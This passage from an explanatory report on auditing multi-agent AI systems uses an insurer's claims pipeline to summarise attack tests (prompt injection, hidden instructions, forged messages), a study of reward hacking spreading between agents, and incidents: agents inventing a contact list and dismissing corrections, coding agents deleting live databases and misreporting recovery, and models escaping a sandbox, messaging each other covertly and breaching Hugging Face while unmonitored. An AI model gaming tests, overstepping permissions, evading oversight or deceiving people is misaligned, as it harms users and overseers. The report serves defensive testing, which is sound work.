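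In 2,104 runs on exam questions in this study, the planner was wrong 377 times. Later agents repaired 179 of the wrong answers and changed 30 correct answers to wrong ones, which left 228 wrong answers. Reid and colleagues cite the study for their statement that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The highest repair rate in the study is 10.01%, but that is a share of all runs, including those with nothing to repair.

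| Planner | Runs | Wrong after the planner | Wrong at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 58 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 789 | 106 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 526 | 213 | 84 |

Reid and colleagues' statement therefore fits the runs where Gemini planned, but not those where GPT-4o did. Gemini made few mistakes, probably on questions that the other models also found hard. GPT-4o made more mistakes, and stronger models followed it in one of its two line-ups. All three models are now old, and exam questions are easier to mark than claims.

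The same pattern could mislead the insurer. The 65% that the assessment agent caught in the worked case may overstate how many real mistakes it would catch, because a tenfold error in an amount is easy to spot and an agent's own errors tend to occur on difficult claims. Testers could check this by collecting errors that triage made in clean runs and feeding them to the later agents.

### Hostile inputs

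An attacker chooses a fault for the harm it can do. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, wrote 300 hostile test cases for teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. There were ten cases for each of six attack types in each field. They tried the attacks on ten models in three arrangements. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded in AutoGen, a framework for building such teams:

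| What the tester does | Orchestrator | Fixed order | Swarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a harmful instruction to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Falsely attributes the request to someone in authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Hides an instruction in material the agents read | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Makes one agent give wrong or senseless output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Makes several agents cooperate towards harm | 4% | 13% | 3% |
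| Makes similar agents contradict one another | 10% | 23% | 14% |

The third attack in a fixed order is closest to a claimant's letter with hidden instructions. But the models range from GPT-4 to Qwen3, so the 56% is weak evidence about current ones. In the tests with injected instructions, Kavathekar and colleagues also gave the agents the harmful tool that the attack called for. The insurer's permissions should prevent an agent from having such a tool.

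The low rates for cooperating agents understate the risk. In several of those cases, one agent carried out its harmful task but the other did not, and the attack did not count as a success. Refusals were also rare. With an orchestrator, the agents refused only about 4% of the hidden instructions, and Kavathekar and colleagues classed another 69% as failed attempts. An attempt that fails today could succeed once the agent has a better model or another tool, so an auditor should record refusals and failed attempts separately.

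*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 300 workflows for 20 types of risk at three levels and reports an average pass rate of 7.1%. A program called EvoAgentX generated the workflows, none of which was a product in use, for seven kinds of work, including coding, research and logistics. A case counted as a pass if a language model acting as judge found no violation.

| Level | Examples of what the tests covered | Average pass rate |
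| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agents | Prompt injection, false information, misuse of tools | 6.8% |
| Messages between agents | Spread of harmful instructions, forged identities | 13.2% |
| Whole system | Cascading failures, rogue agents, lack of monitoring | 1.3% |

Wang, Zeng and colleagues do not name the model behind the workflows or report how often the judge was wrong. Some of the tests also check for safeguards, such as monitoring, that a generated workflow may never have had.

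They also tested four example systems from AG2, another framework for building teams of agents, including a travel planner and a financial analysis tool. Together the systems passed 47 of 480 cases, though each faced only three to eight cases per risk. All four failed every prompt injection test, but with four tests each, a system's true pass rate could still be as high as about 50%. The results are good evidence that teams of agents without added safeguards are easy to attack, but they do not show how a pipeline with narrow permissions would perform.

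The insurer could test its own pipeline with the same kinds of intervention, such as forged messages between agents, false entries in memory and malicious tools. Running each attack with the safeguards on and off would show which safeguards stop it. If the payment agent makes an improper payment only when the permission checks are off, the insurer knows that the checks, not the model, prevent it.

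### Why the test team needs a misbehaving agent

An agent may also break a rule because it has seen another agent do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, and fixed the design of each in writing beforehand. The agents worked on programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

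When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where software labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. After seeing a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against other agents cheating. In one experiment, a reviewing agent approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Vaid found that warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, and 82% did if it was marked "accepted" in the record.

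Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain the whole difference, because in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

Both the 94% and the 44% come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models varied widely. With one accepted cheat visible, cheating rose from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. The tasks were also unusual in that an honest agent could not pass them. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

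Tests with only well-behaved agents could not have revealed the problem. At least one agent in the insurer's tests should break a rule, and the testers should measure what the others do.

The claims pipeline would be exposed if copies of the assessment agent could read one another's past decisions. Testers could plant a decision that skipped the policy check, then run the same 84 claims under four conditions:

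- no past decisions in view;
- only proper decisions;
- the improper decision, marked as approved;
- the improper decision, marked as rejected.

If the agents skip the policy check more often under the third condition than under the second, they are copying the bad example. The fourth condition shows whether rejecting the example is enough to stop this. If it isn't, the insurer could hide past decisions from the agents or have software require a database query before every assessment. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see.

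### Stopping the orchestrator and everything it started

An orchestrator may start other agents, and those agents may keep working after someone stops it. Reid and colleagues list unauthorised copies of agents among the failures that delegation makes possible. If the insurer used an orchestrator to run its claims agents, a stop test could work like this:

1. List every agent, scheduled job and active permission while a batch of test claims is running.
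2. Stop the orchestrator at an awkward moment, such as just after the payment agent has received an instruction.
3. Count the tool calls and messages that follow over the next hour.
4. Try to use the permissions that the stopped agents held.
5. Restart the system and check that it neither loses a claim nor pays one twice.

The insurer might require that no agent take a new action more than ten seconds after the stop. A payment already on its way to the bank may need a separate rule. The evidence should come from the tools' logs, because a stopped orchestrator cannot report what its agents are still doing.

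Testers should also cut off the orchestrator's connection without warning. An orchestrator that receives a stop command may pass it on to its agents, but one that crashes sends nothing, so the agents need a time limit or some other way to detect the loss. The insurer can confirm only that the rented triage agent's access no longer works and that its messages no longer arrive.

*MA-Mesh* (2026) describes a similar test that terminates agents in the middle of a task to see whether the system recovers. A system that does well may automatically replace any agent that disappears, including one a person stopped on purpose. The insurer should run both tests and make sure that a deliberate stop also blocks replacements.

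### Testing the people who approve

In the worked case, 45 corrupted claims reached a manager, who stopped 27. The insurer can measure the share of faulty claims that reviewers catch by placing claims with known faults in the approval queue. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can produce decisions faster than people can examine them, so during the test the queue should move at the speed expected after release.

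If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted claims (70%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, which is too wide to show whether they catch most bad claims. If they caught 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%. The insurer could spread the planted claims over several weeks, because reviewers may look harder if they see many bad ones in one day.

The faults should vary. For example, some claims could have the wrong amount, the wrong bank account or a lapsed policy. Testers could show half the reviewers the agent's explanation and the other half only the documents. If the reviewers who see the explanation catch fewer faults, the explanation is making the check worse.

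Reviewers should know that the insurer plants faulty claims, but not which ones. The test also has to count the good claims reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted claim. Software must block payment of the planted claims whatever the reviewer decides.

Reviewers may have a low catch rate because they get only 30 seconds per claim, or because their screen shows the amount but not the policy, rather than because they are careless. The insurer can repeat the test with fewer claims per hour or a screen that also shows the policy and see whether the rate improves.

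### Unforeseen faults, adaptive attackers and slow drift

Testers can inject only the faults they think of, but records of past incidents can suggest more. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its injected faults on incidents found in 1,774 software repositories for MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. Testers can also use fuzzing, in which a program generates many unusual inputs, but someone still has to define what counts as a failure. *FLARE* (2026), which applies fuzzing to teams of agents, points out that descriptions of what each agent should do are often scattered across prompts, code comments and settings.

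Testing one fault at a time also misses faults that do harm only in combination. If the insurer tests ten faults on each of its four agents, it has 40 single faults but 780 pairs. It could start with pairs in which one fault disables the check that would catch the other, such as a wrong amount and a policy database outage.

Attackers can also learn from each failure, whereas a fixed set of tests like the one in TAMAS doesn't adapt. TrinityGuard tailors some attacks to the agents' instructions, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues leave more advanced attacks that develop over several turns to future work. Human red teams, such as those that attack commercial products, can change their approach during a test. Even an attacker who learns nothing and has a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

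Slow drift is hard to inject because it may not begin with any particular error. Reid and colleagues describe how agents in the same environment can adapt to one another until their shared understanding no longer matches the facts or the original task. Copies of the assessment agent that share a memory might gradually come to treat a missing receipt as normal, even though each decision looks like the ones before it.

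Testing 200 separate claims would not reveal this drift if the agents' memory were cleared each time. The insurer could instead run 10,000 old claims in order, keep the memory, and insert the same 50 reference claims after every thousand. The agents should not be able to store the reference claims, or they might repeat their earlier answers. If the amounts approved for the reference claims rise steadily while the policy rules stay the same, the agents have drifted. But the run covers only one month's volume of claims, so it would miss drift that takes a year to appear.

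## Audits of real systems and failures after release

Few companies publish audit results for their agents. Some of the fuller accounts are in AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026), a Singaporean collection of cases in which companies let outside firms test their AI systems.

### A property company's chatbot

Knovel Engineering, a consultancy that sells AI testing, examined a chatbot before its launch at City Developments Limited (CDL), a listed property company. The chatbot answers managers' questions about CDL's buildings, hotels and finances. A supervisor agent checks the user's role and passes the question to a specialist agent for one of four areas of data. A manager with access only to property data should learn nothing about hotel revenue.

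Knovel tested each of seven user accounts against all four areas, giving 28 combinations. The testers asked for permitted data, forbidden data and mixtures of the two, and also asked questions too vague to answer without clarification. They also logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered ordinary conversations towards forbidden data. To tell leaked figures from invented ones, they then had to compare the replies with those that authorised accounts received.

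In the case study *CityInsights*, the chatbot blocked most direct attempts to get forbidden data. It also refused an indirect question about that data at the start of a conversation, but answered the same question when testers asked it after several legitimate ones. Neither a long conversation nor indirect wording caused the leak on its own, so a tester who tried them separately would have passed the system. When testers gave partly wrong details, the chatbot also tended to disclose the right ones by correcting them.

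CDL designed the system to block a forbidden request before any agent retrieved data. The leak suggests that this block depended partly on how a model interpreted the question. A database that checks the user's account on every query would not have that weakness.

Knovel also asked for the same figures in different words. Sometimes the chatbot replied "unknown" when the figure existed, which is a clear failure. It also gave one average lease term as both 0.02 and 0.0177 years. The case study counts this as an error, but 0.02 is 0.0177 rounded to two decimal places. If CDL had set the required precision in advance, it would be clear whether this was a fault.

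After repairs, Knovel repeated its tests. The leak had closed and the figures were consistent, but the chatbot had lost the useful ability to explain which agents and databases it used. It now refused such questions as out of scope. A tester who reran only the failed cases would have missed this, so the insurer should rerun its whole set of tests after every repair.

The audit covered about 1,000 interactions and took Knovel about 240 hours and CDL about 50, including the second round. The case study doesn't report how many interactions failed, or how many times Knovel repeated the leaking conversation after the repair. Even 20 repeats without a leak would be compatible with a leak in up to 14% of such conversations.

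### Computer-use agents in public services

A computer-use agent uses a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, so a list of its tools reveals little about what it can do. Google and three Singaporean agencies tested such agents for about four months from August 2025. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses: checking government websites for faults, testing chatbots for safety, and helping people apply for social assistance.

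In the website trial, testers planted dead pages, filler text and wrong addresses, and the agent found them. This is a good design because the testers knew the right answers beforehand.

The chatbot trial had more trouble. CSA concludes that agents can reliably test chatbots on a large scale, though not without errors. According to IMDA, one source of error was that the agent read the screen through screenshots and had difficulty reproducing long replies accurately. This is a serious fault because a safety test needs an exact record of what the chatbot wrote. The testers also built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions, and in some runs the agent followed them and visited arbitrary web addresses. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted sites would limit the damage.

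In the social assistance trial, the agent often put personal details into applications that did not need them. Reviewers who read its reasoning found that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received. The insurer's intake agent could copy a whole medical report into a claim for the same two reasons. Clearer rules on relevance might fix the errors of judgment, while a form with no room for extra details would reduce both problems.

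CSA's description of this trial's outcome mentions the agent's ability to guide applicants but omits the unnecessary details, although it lists privacy among the general risks. Auditors who rely on a published summary should therefore also look for the detailed findings.

### GovTech's staged release

GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, tested coding agents and then released them in stages. According to IMDA, GovTech gave its staff Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, the agents could not connect to outside tool servers, and staff could use them only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data.

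During that phase, GovTech built central logging and a controlled route to approved tool servers, and had a red team attack the safeguards. The second phase was just beginning in May 2026. It extends the agents to developers in other government agencies and later to contractors, and adds approved tools gradually, starting with the design program Figma.

Constant requests for approval were tiring people, so GovTech also changed its controls to let users run agents in a sandbox where some commands need no approval. For those commands, containment replaces a human check, so the sandbox itself needs to be tested.

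IMDA mentions early problems with network settings but gives no failure counts and no criteria for moving from one phase to the next. The case is a sensible model for limiting harm, but it does not show how much harm the phases prevented.

Suppose the insurer's first stage covers 500 claims, each below $500. If all 500 payments are correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.6%, or up to 60 errors in a month with 10,000 claims. This bound applies only to small claims, so each later stage needs its own evidence. The insurer should write down its criteria for expanding before the first stage starts, so that good early results can't influence them.

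### Red teams for hire

A law firm that sells adversarial testing describes on Mondaq how it assessed a consumer assistant that handles everyday tasks. Its testers had only the chat window that any customer can use. They gained full control of the environment in which the agent ran, removed the agent's safety rules, and showed how a message from the agent could attack another user's agent. The agent also planned further attacks for them, which they did not carry out.

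An inspection could have found one of the main weaknesses without an attack. The safety rules were in an ordinary text file, and the agent's account had permission to change it. The firm says it often finds this problem, along with unnecessary tools, badly stored passwords and cloud accounts with too many rights. But it does not name the product or say how many products it has tested, so readers cannot check the findings or tell how common the weaknesses are.

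Scale AI, which also sells such tests, starts by listing the kinds of harm an agent might do. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports that the list usually has about 15 categories, some general and some specific to the customer. For each category, Scale writes examples of safe, bad and borderline output. It then tests the agent with automated prompts, after which human testers play casual users, trolls and hackers.

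The borderline examples are worth copying. Suppose one of the insurer's categories is promises about payment. "We have received your claim" is safe, and "we will pay you $1,050" is bad if nobody has assessed the claim. "Claims like yours usually succeed" is borderline, and two reviewers could easily disagree about it unless the insurer decides beforehand how to classify it.

IT Brew reports that Scale's testers, working on a project for a professional services firm, got the agents to break their rules 68% of the time in a multi-turn task. It does not report the number of attempts or which rules the agents broke. Scale's rules can cover anything from mentioning a competitor to offering an illegal loan, so the 68% rate is evidence that skilled testers often succeed, but it doesn't measure how much harm customers would face. As a testing firm, Scale also benefits when people hear that untested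 agents fail.

### A contact list that never existed

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In June 2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, although people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. AI Digest, which runs the Village, also recorded in its log that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that were not there.

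Reid and colleagues suggest that the system could have recorded who created each shared file and on what evidence. That record would almost certainly have shown an auditor that Sonnet had made the file itself. It is much less certain that the agents would have heeded it, since they had already ignored direct corrections. Using models from different companies would probably not have been enough either, because the group was already mixed. Software that refused to treat an empty file as a document would have been a more dependable safeguard.

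The insurer can test for this before release by submitting 50 claims whose letters mention a police report that the claimant never attached. If the intake agent creates an empty entry called "police report" and the assessment agent counts the report as received, the pipeline has the same fault. This test would probably show whether later agents accept a missing document, but it would not show how often an agent invents one without prompting, as o3 did.

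The problem has persisted with better models. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the Village after it had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day. Agents spent a day searching for another document they had invented, and interpreted people's corrections as gaslighting. After a charity politely turned down a tool the agents had built, their later messages claimed that the charity was using it to check more than 100 million people.

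Kozobarich points out that the Village is not a controlled experiment. Its agents have open-ended goals and long memories, so they probably invent and spread more than a narrow claims pipeline would. The insurer should still look for the same problem wherever its agents share notes or remember earlier claims.

### Deleted databases

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and reports a 30-hour outage.

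Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explains that the agent found a long-lived access key on disk and used it to send a delete command through an API. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API deleted data immediately. The founder of PocketOS blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder criticised the key's broad permissions, the lack of any confirmation step, and the storage of backups on the same volume as the live data.

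Listing every key the agent could reach, and what each one gave access to, would very probably have revealed this problem. A recovery drill, in which staff pretend they have lost the live storage and try to restore the data, would almost certainly have revealed where the backups were.

Ordinary test runs could easily have missed the fault, because the agent was doing a routine task and a few hundred clean runs cannot rule out a rare mistake.

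A similar deletion had already happened in July 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live data. Fortune (2025) reports that the company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. The agent had also told the customer that restoring the data would not work, but the customer recovered it. Staff should therefore try the restoration themselves during a recovery drill instead of relying on the agent's output.

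In both cases, an agent doing development work could reach live data. The insurer should check that no key in its test system works on the live claims database. It should also try to delete a copy of the database through every available interface, because one interface may lack a safeguard that another has.

The PocketOS case also shows a weakness in incident records. The OECD entry, whose summary is labelled "AI generated", reports significant data loss. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since recovered the database and that the customer has all of its data. Railway has an interest in reporting a full recovery, but an auditor who read only the OECD entry would not know about the claim.

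### Why the test environment needs an audit

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and then broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had run the test without some of the safeguards in its products.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) shows that many parts of a test environment can need checking. OpenAI used software to monitor the models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company later ran the software on records of the incident and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

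That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI based it on the monitoring system it had in August, which it had already improved using what it learned from the incident. A simple check, in which someone plants a forbidden action and waits for the alarm, would have shown that no monitor was running. It is less certain that an alarm would have led someone to stop the tests in time.

An internal team saw early signs in late May, when it noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those messages were. Staff repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed. An auditor could have asked who had the authority to stop a test and which warnings had to reach that person. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert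 unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Another test of the isolation itself might not have helped, because OpenAI had already tested the environment and the models got out through flaws that nobody knew about. This is a good reason to have several independent safeguards rather than rely on a sandbox alone.

The tasks were also part of the problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. An auditor could have flagged these tasks and asked for a way for agents to give up on them. This could plausibly have reduced the pressure to cheat, but OpenAI does not report testing that change alone.

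In August, OpenAI (2026) described an incident at Irregular, an outside security testing firm, whose test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The name of an invented target happened to match a real website, and a model attacked that website. Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment, or looking up the invented name, would almost certainly have revealed the danger.

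The UK's AISI deliberately gave the agents it was testing internet access. The testers listed the systems that the agents could attack but did not explicitly tell the agents how they could use the internet. AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of these events, but limiting the connection would have been a stronger control.

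An insurer that tests a claims pipeline faces much smaller risks than a laboratory that tests hacking. But a test payment agent with a real bank password could still send real money. Before the first run, the insurer should audit the environment:

| Question | How to check |
| --- | --- |
| Can the agents reach anything real? | Try to connect to the internet, the bank and the live claims database from inside |
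| Are the invented details really invented? | Look up every web address, email address and account number in the test claims |
| Do the monitors work? | Plant a forbidden action and time the alert |
| Can an agent give up? | Include a claim that nobody can settle and see whether the agent reports it |
| Can someone stop the test? | Have the person on duty do it, without help |

### Which audits and failures become public

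Companies usually choose which of their successes to publish. At an industry event that AI Verify Foundation summarised, the bank OCBC said it had cut its client onboarding from three days to 30 minutes, and Checkmate, which checks suspected scams and false claims, reported 98% accuracy. The summary does not give the number of errors that reached customers. CDL's case is more informative because it includes a leak and a fix that caused a new fault, but CDL and Knovel both agreed to join a programme that promotes testing.

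Reid and colleagues write that databases of AI incidents mostly record harm that is already public, and that companies have reasons to protect their reputations. An agent that underpays one insurance claim in 200 probably won't make the news the way a deleted database does, and the insurer might never notice the error. Reid and colleagues know of no collection of the subtler failures that companies find internally, although records of these would be more useful to an auditor than another report of a deleted database.

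Public accounts of even well-known incidents can be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own investigation of the Hugging Face incident on the same day as OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found things that OpenAI had not disclosed.

Case reports also lack a comparison group. If GovTech's agents cause no serious incident, the staged release may have prevented one, or none may have happened anyway. In Glinska's *AI Agents Are Learning to Skirt the Rules*, an executive at SnowCrash Labs, which sells tests of AI models, similarly says that logs record what an agent did but not what it would have done under other conditions.

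Researchers would have to compare similar audited and unaudited pipelines over time to measure the effect of audits. If 2% of unaudited pipelines had a serious failure each year and an audit halved that rate, a study would need about 2,300 pipelines in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after a year.

During the staged release, the insurer could randomly send half of the suitable claims to the pipeline and half to its staff, then have reviewers check both sets without knowing which handled each claim. This would show whether the pipeline makes more mistakes than the people it is meant to replace, though it would not measure what the audit achieved.

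## What can be checked about an agent supplied by another company

After PocketOS lost its database, people could trace the deletion to one access key and look up what that key allowed. The insurer could do the same for three of its four agents. For the fourth, a rented triage agent, the insurer sees only the claims it sends and the answers it gets back.

A customer cannot examine the design, settings or running state of another company's agent, and each company's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary. Reid and colleagues call this cross-organisational opacity. If the agent begins to mark burst pipes as low priority, the provider may have switched to a cheaper model, reworded the prompt, or passed part of the work to a third company's agent, and the customer could not tell from outside which had happened.

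Even an honest provider may be unable to name the model its agent uses. TechTarget's *Microsoft Foundry ties in with Agent 365* describes a router in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and hosting agents, that automatically picks a model based on the accuracy, speed or cost a developer wants. A provider using such a router would have to list the models the router may pick and log which one handled each claim.

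| What the insurer wants to know | What it can find out alone | What it needs from the provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the agent sort claims correctly? | Its error rate on claims with known answers | Known weaknesses and earlier test results |
| Which model and prompt does it use? | Almost nothing | Version numbers and a fingerprint of the prompt |
| Does it pass work to other agents? | Occasional hints | A list of those agents and the data each receives |
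| Has it changed? | A jump in errors or response times | Advance notice and a version label on each answer |
| Why did it make this mistake? | What went in and what came out | The log of the run |
| What happens to claimants' data? | Which data it sent | Records of storage, access and deletion |

### Testing and limiting the agent from outside

The insurer can measure the triage agent's accuracy before release without any help, and then keep measuring to detect changes. Suppose the agent gets 3% of claims wrong in those tests. Each week the insurer mixes in 200 old claims, chosen at random, and raises an alarm if the agent gets 12 or more of them wrong. If the error rate is still 3%, this produces about one false alarm a year. If it has risen to 8%, the alarm has an 88% chance of going off in a given week.

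Smaller changes are much harder to spot. A rise from 3% to 4% would trigger the alarm only about 11% of the time, even though it would mean 100 more wrong claims a month. Outside tests can therefore catch a bad update fairly quickly, but they are a poor substitute for update announcements from the provider.

The insurer could check for hidden subcontractors or careless data handling by putting a unique web address that it owns into a few test claims. If a computer unconnected with the provider opens the address, the claim has probably reached a party the insurer didn't know about. A lack of visits is only weak evidence that the claim stayed with the provider.

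Limiting what the agent receives and returns requires less trust than testing it does. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) reports that controls on an agent's connections must check the information exchanged as well as the destination. The insurer's original settings let the triage agent read and write the whole claim record. The insurer could instead send it four fields and accept only three back: the claim number, one of eight claim types, and one of three levels of urgency. The agent could still sort a claim wrongly, but it could no longer change an amount or pass on a claimant's hidden instructions.

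Reid and colleagues also suggest sending placeholders instead of personal details. The triage agent would receive a code in place of the policyholder's name and date of birth, while separate software on the insurer's side keeps the list that links codes to people. This matters more when another company supplies the agent, because the insurer cannot take data back once the provider has it. The remaining risk is the claimant's own description of the accident, which the triage agent needs to read and which may name people.

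Because the triage agent can assign only three levels of urgency, the insurer can also work out the worst case, which is that the agent marks every claim as low priority. The insurer can guard against this without knowing how the agent works. Its own software could send staff any claim that mentions an injury, whatever urgency the agent assigns, and alert them if the share of urgent claims suddenly falls.

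### What providers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of what suppliers disclose. It covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents selected from 95 candidates: 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. For each agent, it records 45 fields of information as of the end of 2025, drawn from public documents and developers' replies. It does not include tests of the agents' behaviour.

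| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| Documented outside testing | 3 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Runs autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |

Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex were the three agents with documented outside testing. Four agents are in neither of the two groups for outside testing. The count of safety reports is also a little uncertain, because one of the case studies in the same paper lists only two agents as having their own report.

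Developers of business platforms, the products most like the triage agent, disclosed the least. Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, and 66% of these were empty for business platforms, compared with 44% for chat assistants. These developers tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

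In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. An insurer should therefore expect a provider to reply "our agent runs on a thoroughly tested model", which gives no evidence about the agent's prompt, tools or handling of claims.

The insurer can conclude from an empty field only that public documents give it nothing to check. Staufer and colleagues distinguish "none found", where they saw no public information, from "none", where they confirmed that something did not exist. A supplier may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or may share them with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

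Silence after a direct request is more informative, though still not proof. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and the companies behind only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments. But an insurer about to sign a contract has far more leverage than academics asking for corrections. If the provider still won't show any test results, even under a confidentiality agreement, the insurer should plan as though none exist.

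The figures are almost a year old, and they leave out agents built for a single domain, such as one that only sorts insurance claims. A small specialist company might disclose more or less than the companies in the Index. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and even a full set of documents does not show how an agent will behave with another company's data and tools.

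### What hosting platforms offer

If the provider hosts its agent on a large platform, it probably has testing tools within reach. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from 18 November 2026, describes the set available in Foundry:

| Tool | What it does | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails | Apply safety controls while the agent runs | Whether the provider has set up the right ones |
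| Safety Rubric Evaluators | Score the agent against its specification and safety policies | Whether the language model that does the scoring is right |
| AI Red Teaming Agent | Attacks the agent automatically and counts successes | Kinds of attack it does not try |
| Compliance view | Shows which agents, models and tools violate company policies | Whether an agent that follows the policies gives correct answers |

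The compliance view most resembles the insurer's inspection of its own agents' settings. An administrator can, for example, permit only approved models, tools and outbound connections, then see which agents break a rule and why. If the triage provider shared this view, the insurer could answer several of the questions in the first table above, but the view would not show whether the agent recognises an urgent claim.

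Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* describes a tool that automates attacks. The tool takes a harmful request from a prepared set, disguises it, for instance by reversing the letters or hiding it in a document that the agent will read, and sends it to the agent. A language model then judges whether the attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. For agents, the tool tests for forbidden actions, leaks of sensitive data, and failure to follow the task's rules.

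In the December 2025 version of that document, the test for data leaks used single exchanges in English and searched the replies for recognisable formats. It would have missed a diagnosis written in ordinary words. It would also have missed the leak in CDL's chatbot, which appeared only after several earlier questions. By May 2026, testers could set the number of turns in an attack that tries to make the agent take forbidden actions.

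A more serious limit for the insurer is that the tool works only on models and certain kinds of agent in the user's own Foundry project, according to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*. The provider could therefore use it on the triage agent, but the insurer could not. The December version also excluded calls between connected agents, the part of a pipeline that an auditor most wants to attack.

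Open tools partly fill the gap. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Open Sources AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) describes PyRIT, the software behind the red teaming agent, as a tool for security researchers to attack a finished system as a black box. RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT, is for engineers still developing the system. The insurer could use PyRIT on the rented agent, with the provider's permission, while the provider uses RAMPART before each update. Microsoft has also released ASSERT, which turns a company's own policies into tests and works with any developer's software.

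Microsoft's competitors took a lighter approach at the end of 2025, at least in public. Staufer and colleagues found that Salesforce, Zapier and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offered guardrails as optional modules and gave little information about built-in protection. HubSpot required a person to approve actions by default, but customers could turn this off for agents that start automatically. On platforms like these, whoever builds the agent bears most of the responsibility for testing, and for triage that is the provider.

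A platform may offer a tool that the provider has not used. Microsoft writes in *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* that hosting changes "where the code runs, not who owns the outcome". It also lists several features still in preview in October 2026, including controls on outbound network connections, and advises against relying on preview features for live systems.

If a provider says "we use Foundry's red teaming," the insurer should still ask when the provider last ran it, on which version of the agent, with how many attacks of each kind, and with what results. If 50 attempts to extract personal data all failed, the true success rate for attacks like those could still be as high as 6%. If the provider tested only for hateful content, the result has almost no bearing on claims.

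### How marketplaces vet agents, skills and connectors

A provider may also build its agent from marketplace parts, such as skills (packaged instructions and code for a task) or connectors to other software. Staufer and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in The Decoder that malicious skills had turned OpenClaw into a way of delivering malware.

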